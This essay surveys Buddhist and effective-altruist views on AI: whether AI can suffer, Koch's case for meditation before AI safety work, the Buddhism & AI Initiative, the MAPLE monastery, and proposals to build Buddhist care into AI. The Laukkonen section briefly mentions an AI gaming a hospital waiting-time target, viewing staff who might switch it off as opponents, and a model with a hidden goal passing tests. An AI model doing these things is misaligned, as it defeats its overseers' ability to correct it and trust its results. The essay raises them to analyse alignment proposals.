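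A writer in Tricycle takes the other side. A Dharma teacher had told ChatGPT that colleagues at a meditation centre liked its poem, and the chatbot replied with "heartfelt gratitude", which the writer found troubling. The writer's argument has three steps:

1. Buddhist ethics aims to reduce suffering, so people have obligations only to beings that can suffer.
2. AI systems do not suffer.
3. People therefore owe nothing to AI systems themselves.

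The writer compares an AI to a lawn mower, which nobody can wrong, even though its owner can wrong a neighbour by using it to shred the neighbour's lawn. The writer also rejects the appeal to no-self, arguing that the Buddha never said humans have no self and regarded the dispute as a distraction from practice. The writer thinks any self an AI might have is not the kind that suffers.

The first step is standard Buddhist ethics and the conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on the second step. The writer sees no reason to think an AI is more conscious than a stone, and says that stones do not feel because they have no nerves or sensorimotor systems. That may persuade a secular Buddhist who thinks feeling depends on biology. A traditional Buddhist can hardly insist that feeling requires nerves, because traditional cosmology includes gods who have no bodies. She would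 have to ask whether a being could be reborn as an AI, which nobody knows how to check.

The writer grants that everything, even a stone, might be conscious to some degree. This gives little support to the view that AI can suffer, because consciousness that simple need not include pain.

Behaviour is also weaker evidence of sentience in AI than in animals. If an animal tends a wound, or gives up something it wants in order to avoid harm, that is some evidence that it feels pain. The philosophers Andrews and Birch argue that such tests fail for language models because their training data includes human discussions of which behaviours are convincing signs of sentience. ChatGPT's thanks are therefore very weak evidence that it feels gratitude, though they don't show that it lacks feelings, since a chatbot with feelings might write the same words.

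Many specialists are less confident than the Tricycle writer, at least about future systems. In Caviola's 2025 survey of 67 experts, from fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting, most put the chance that computer systems with subjective experience will exist by 2050 at 50% or more. The chance of digital suffering could be lower, because a system might have only neutral or pleasant experiences. Some of the experts study digital minds professionally, which may make them more inclined than others to expect such minds. But even a fifth of 50% is 10%, which is a large risk to ignore for someone who has vowed to save all sentient beings.

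The Tricycle writer reasonably worries about the opposite mistake, that lonely people will confuse talking to machines with human company. A meditator can include digital minds in her metta practice without much risk of this. Giving AI systems legal protection, or funding their welfare with money that could have gone to animals, would need evidence that meditation cannot provide.

AI could also matter to animals whether or not it ever suffers, because people may rely on it for decisions that affect animals. Advocates of "moral alignment" want to build AI that cares about all sentient beings. On the EA Forum, a reader asked one such advocate how Buddhist ethics could help. The reader recommended the Diamond Sutra, a Mahayana text that invites practitioners to let go of the notions of self, human being, living being and life span. The reader said that practising its insights had made them more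 compassionate and less focused on humans. The advocate, who practises Vipassana, or insight meditation, did not claim a deep understanding of no-self but thought Buddhist teaching could lead people to a view centred on sentience and experience.

The two were discussing how people's attitudes change, not how to train a model. The sutra would also need careful interpretation before anyone applied it to AI, because a system that literally gave up the notion of living beings would have trouble identifying whom to protect.

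## What do Buddhists around effective altruism say about AI risk?

Buddhists and meditators who write about AI for an EA audience mostly agree that advanced AI could be disastrous, but they disagree about what to do first. Jack Koch, who used to work on AI safety, thinks people may do more good by ending their own suffering and then helping others end theirs. The founders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative want Buddhist communities to have a say in how AI develops. Members of a monastic community in Vermont think people need to train their minds before they can handle AI well, and a few academics want to build Buddhist principles into AI systems. No public source identifies any of them as a member of Buddhists in EA.

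### Ending suffering first

Koch (2024), in *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety*, describes a future he thinks most effective altruists want, one with no suffering and a great deal of happiness. He asks readers to suppose they could permanently stop suffering within five to ten years. Koch believes Buddhist practice makes this possible and says he knows this from his own experience. If he is right, people who postpone the practice to work on AI need a reason for doing so.

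Koch accepts that AI safety work should come first if transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution) is close, would probably be catastrophic without more safety work, and would probably be safe with it. He is most doubtful that more work would help.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a researcher would live another fifty years if AI didn't kill her, and that five years of full-time practice would end her suffering. Suppose also that transformative AI is ten years away and has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If she practices first, she gets five years free of suffering before AI arrives and an 80% chance of forty more, which is 37 years on average. If she works on safety until AI arrives and then practices, she has an 80% chance of 35 years free of suffering, or 28 on average. Even if her work removed the whole risk, she would get 35 years,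 which is still less than 37.

| AI arrives in | Risk without her work | Train first | Safety first, no effect on the risk | Safety first, risk removed | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100% | 5 years | 0 years | 35 years | 14 percentage points |
| 10 years | 20% | 37 years | 28 years | 35 years | impossible |
| 3 years | 20% | 36 years | 33.6 years | 42 years | 6 percentage points |

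The first row is close to an example Koch gives of a world where it makes sense to work on safety first. The last row shows why timing matters, since she loses little from a short delay. Forecasts have shortened since Koch wrote, and Worley (2026) says in *Giving Up on Saving the World* that the timeline to superintelligence "is looking short". But hardly anyone acting alone could cut the risk by six percentage points. If she cut it by one in a million, she would gain about 22 minutes and lose 2.4 years.

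However, these sums include only the researcher's own suffering, and if she had taken the bodhisattva vow, she would have to count everyone else's too. Suppose that one in a thousand of the world's eight billion people would eventually end their suffering if humanity survived, and that each would then live 42 years free of it. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk would then be worth 336 years free of suffering, far more than the 2.4 she gives up. Training first could still do more good if she became a good enough teacher to lead about ten people to awakening who wouldn't otherwise have reached it. But if ordinary lives are worth saving too, the same cut in risk saves 8,000 people on average, which few meditation teachers could match.

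Koch also weakens his own case by asking why people can't both practice and work on AI safety. He made progress towards ending his suffering while working on AI safety. If others can do that, practice takes some of their evenings and some retreats, and they have little reason to leave the field. Koch says he isn't telling anyone to stop working on AI safety. He mainly wants effective altruists to treat the end of suffering as a cause area. Most of them would first want better evidence than a few people's reports of their own minds. EA Forum readers voted the post down to −8 and left no comments.

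A LessWrong writer who is not a Buddhist went further after visiting Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal. The writer thinks the prospect of extinction gives people a chance to let go of all hope, as the Buddha did. A commenter called this "extraordinarily bad advice for the current moment in history", because people can still influence how AI turns out. The writer replied that people without hope or worry often work harder than anyone else, and that hope and struggle might themselves cause the catastrophe.

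The commenter has the stronger argument. Some people probably do work better when they are less afraid, but the writer's only evidence is personal acquaintances. The writer also suggests accepting AI's superiority from the start and becoming useful to it, which would be a bad idea if its goals were harmful. Koch's argument does not depend on giving up hope, so this criticism mostly does not apply to him.

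### Bringing Buddhists into the debate

Chris Scammell, former chief operating officer of the London AI safety startup Conjecture, announced the Buddhism & AI Initiative on the EA Forum and LessWrong in August 2025. He had lived in a Tibetan Buddhist monastery when he moved to London to join Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, provided the initiative's first funding. The other leaders are Peter Hershock, a philosopher of technology at the East-West Center; Alex Sarkissian, a Buddhist chaplain; and Ryan Stagg and Austin Pick, who had both worked for Buddhist or contemplative institutions.

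Scammell described the project as an attempt to get Buddhists "up to speed" on AI, and gave three reasons for doing so. Buddhists have thought about minds and ethics for 2,600 years. Leaders such as the Dalai Lama have moral authority that could help with peacemaking and AI governance, though Buddhists are less prepared for this than the Catholic Church. And meditation may help people cope if AI makes life much less stable.

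The last reason is the easiest to accept, because it doesn't require Buddhists to influence any government or AI company. The hope that Buddhists can act as peacemakers rests partly on their numbers. Scammell estimates that about half of the world's 600 million Buddhists live in China. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Why Buddhism and AI?* suggests that Buddhism could help ease tensions between China and the United States, and reports that some unofficial talks have begun in Buddhist circles. But the Chinese state supervises religious bodies closely, so their numbers don't give Buddhists much say over Chinese AI policy.

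The founders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative planned to map existing work, decide with others what was missing, and then help fund the best projects. By the launch, they had spoken to more than fifty Buddhist leaders, AI professionals and others. Much of their public work since has been educational. They co-sponsored a Tricycle panel in March 2026 on being in "right relationship" with AI, and helped run Tricycle's July event, *Can AI Help Your Practice (And Should It)?*. Samita's *Buddhism & AI* (2026) advertised an online talk by Scammell in May. The initiative's *Exploring Buddhist Perspectives on AI* was a free workshop in Boulder, Colorado, that also welcomed people who choose not to use AI.

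None of this shows that the Initiative has changed how anyone builds or regulates AI, though that would be a lot to expect of a small group in its first year. Travagnin (2026) observes in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists so far mostly use AI and put much less effort into shaping it. Scammell told Religion News Service that Buddhists would have to step far outside their comfort zones to have much impact, since many have little experience working with policy professionals.

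Hershock has a more basic objection to mainstream thinking about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right aims and values. He says that from a Buddhist point of view, "aligning with human interests is the worst thing possible". He points to wars, domestic violence, hunger and climate change, and thinks people need to work on themselves before they align AI with human interests.

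Hershock is right that an AI that faithfully served its owner's greed could do enormous harm. But many alignment researchers would agree, and some hope to align AI with what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. His objection also doesn't address the technical problem, because a company that wanted its AI to be compassionate would still need a reliable way to make it so. And if humans have to improve first, AI developers have to wait, so his view works best as an argument for slowing down. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who used to develop AI for Singapore's government, suggests something similar when she says that Buddhists "really believe in the pause", though she meant stopping to watch and think, not a law.

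### The Monastic Academy

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, or MAPLE, is a Buddhist training centre in Vermont led by Soryu Forall. In 2026 a monk who trains there for part of each year wrote about the academy on the EA Forum. The monk had spent three years organising EA groups with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, joined a Canadian branch of the academy in April 2020, and was later ordained at a monastery in India.

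Residents at the academy train themselves to notice their intentions, even during chores such as mopping. The monk thinks people who join large systems without noticing their intentions make worse choices. The monk also says the academy now teaches that "the whole of the AI problem is religious" and that the whole of the solution is too. The community wants to create a new religion, based on what the Buddha discovered, to guide AI. The monk doesn't explain how it would do this.

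In *The Case for MAPLE*, Goldenberg (2026) argues that a bias in the human mind keeps producing existential risks. Goldenberg claims that serious spiritual training in a monastery can correct this bias, and that the rationalist community's methods for thinking more clearly are not enough. Goldenberg, who has lived at the academy for more than five years and was once its head of operations, also argues that its approach could be valuable even though few people live there, because people working on existential risk have neglected it.

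People's greed, fear and self-deception probably make AI more dangerous, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have to overcome them in a monastery. Worley lists past threats that many people worked together to address, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. The people who solved those problems mostly needed rules that made selfish people behave better, and did not need to awaken first. Goldenberg could reply that AI leaves less room for error, but that also makes it harder to rely on training that takes years. The academy would have a stronger case if its former residents had made unusually good decisions at AI companies or in government.

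Meditation doesn't determine what someone will decide about AI, either, and a person who meditates can still take part in the race to build it. The founders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative note that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, credits meditation with helping him keep a clear mind at work.

Goldenberg wrote the defence because Kyle Hubbard had criticised MAPLE on LessWrong as a "high-control group", a term for organisations that heavily control their members' lives. Goldenberg calls the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused", and says that staying silent would have been easier for someone about to leave and look for work. That is a fair point, but five years in a community can also make a person loyal to it. Monasteries control people's days by design, so the schedule alone is weak evidence that MAPLE is a high-control group. It matters more whether residents can disagree with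 the teacher, keep outside friendships and leave without being punished.

The academy drew wider attention that month. Mac Ghlionn (2026), in *Silicon Valley's latest cult is a wake-up call for Christians*, mentions a long New Yorker article about it. LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026), a Greek article whose title calls the group a sect, reports that the academy went viral after its leader, who hopes to "conquer" Silicon Valley, warned that AI threatens human consciousness. Headlines about cults are poor evidence of how the academy treats its residents. Mac Ghlionn also wrote his opinion piece for Christian readers, so he had his own religious reasons for concern.

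### Building care into AI

In 2023 the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman on stage whether developers could build the bodhisattva vow into an AI system. Altman joked that Kornfield should write ten pages of collective values and "we'd have the system just do that". Developers can already do part of this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. It is harder to get a very capable system to keep following the principles when nobody can check its work.

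Thomas Doctor directs the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research institute in Nepal. In *Care as the Driver of Intelligence* (2022), he and his colleagues link an agent's intelligence to how far its concern extends in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it now, while a person can work to benefit their grandchildren. A bodhisattva's concern has no limit, because the bodhisattva vow covers all beings. The researchers therefore recommend the vow as a design principle for AI. Doctor told Religion News Service that an AI trained on its own version of the vow would offer a way to think about superintelligence.

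Doctor's proposal needs the AI to care about other beings for their own sake, but a wider range of goals doesn't guarantee that. A dictator who wants to rule the world for a thousand years is concerned with distant places and times without being kind. Scammell, who takes Buddhism as seriously as Doctor does, is unsure that building and enlightening a superintelligence is the way to a better future. He prefers to help many people understand the problem and contribute themselves.

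Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, offer a more detailed plan. They worry that external controls will fail once AI systems are much more capable than the people overseeing them, so they want to build four principles into how a system understands the world. Suppose a hospital gives an AI the job of cutting waiting times:

- **Mindfulness** means watching one's own processes and their consequences. The AI would notice that it had started sending patients home too early to meet its target.
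- **Emptiness** means treating goals, beliefs and values as approximations that depend on context. The AI would see the waiting-time target as a rough measure of good care.
- **Non-duality** means loosening the boundary between self and other. The AI would not treat the staff who might switch it off as opponents.
- **Boundless care** means concern for all beings without favourites. The AI would consider sick people who had never made it onto the waiting list.

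The researchers suggest several ways to build these in, such as adding them to an AI's constitution or rewarding them in its step-by-step reasoning. In the longer term they favour active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to keep its predictions and experience consistent.

Emptiness is the riskiest of the four. It could stop an AI from pursuing a badly chosen target to the point of disaster, but an AI that treats every value as an approximation might also convince itself that it needn't be honest. Boundless care is supposed to prevent that, but care is also a value, so the researchers need to explain why emptiness wouldn't weaken it too.

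In a pilot test, Laukkonen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to reflect on the principles before answering. This improved its results on AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests, and combining the principles worked particularly well. A later version of the paper reports an improvement of *d* = 0.96, which means that the average scores with and without the prompt differed by 0.96 times the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer with the prompt was better than about 83% of answers without it.

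The later version also reports a *d* above 7 for cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An effect that large would be astonishing in a study of people, but it is less surprising for a language model, which may behave almost the same way every time. If the model cooperated 30% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it, and the results typically varied by only eight percentage points, *d* would be 7.5. A prompt about boundless care and the unity of self and other also comes close to telling the model to cooperate.

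These tests show that GPT-4o can follow Buddhist instructions and that doing so makes some of its answers safer. They don't show that it has stable values, because a prompt doesn't change the model itself. Without the prompt, the model goes back to its usual behaviour, and another user could prompt it to be selfish. A model with a hidden goal, one of the main problems Laukkonen and colleagues want to solve, might also give excellent answers in order to pass. Researchers could test for stable values by training the principles into a model, removing the prompt, and giving it long tasks in which cheating would help it succeed and there is no sign that it is being watched. They would also need to compare it with a model trained on another ethical tradition to find out whether Buddhism adds anything.

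The psychologist Crockett, in *What AI Can't Know*, doubts that anyone can program compassion, because people develop ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships. That may be true of compassion in the full Buddhist sense, but for safety it might be enough for an AI to act reliably as a compassionate person would, whether or not it feels anything.

### Worley on alignment from within

Worley also wants AI to be good without constant outside control, though he doesn't mention Buddhism when he argues for it. In "Endogenous Alignment", published in July 2026, he compares AI training to raising children. Parents first use rewards and punishments, and by adulthood most people keep themselves in line through fear, shame or guilt. A few go further and want to do what is right. He thinks current training resembles the first stage, because it shapes what a model does without giving it a motive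 to stay good. In his view, developers need to give AI that motive before they can build superintelligence that doesn't kill people, and doing so will probably require systems that keep learning after their initial training.

One commenter objected that Worley starts too late. A baby initially depends on its parents for almost everything, and later moral training may rely on what the baby learns from that relationship, which language models don't have. Worley agreed that he had missed this, and in October he published a follow-up, "Endogenous Alignment Requires Dependence". Another commenter pointed out that the abilities an AI needs to become properly aligned may also make it dangerous. This is a serious problem for Worley's approach, since an AI that has its own motives and keeps learning could change in ways its developers never tested.

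By November, 25 years after he first set out to protect the world from superintelligent AI, Worley had decided to stop trying to save it by himself. His reasons were that he was recovering from a concussion, had taken on more at work, and thought the most promising work was now in policy and politics, which he had long avoided. He does not give Buddhist non-attachment as a reason. He still believes that people can prevent a catastrophe if many contribute, and he writes to and calls his political representatives about it. Koch had also doubted that his own efforts would make much difference to AI, but he took this as a reason to put ending suffering first.
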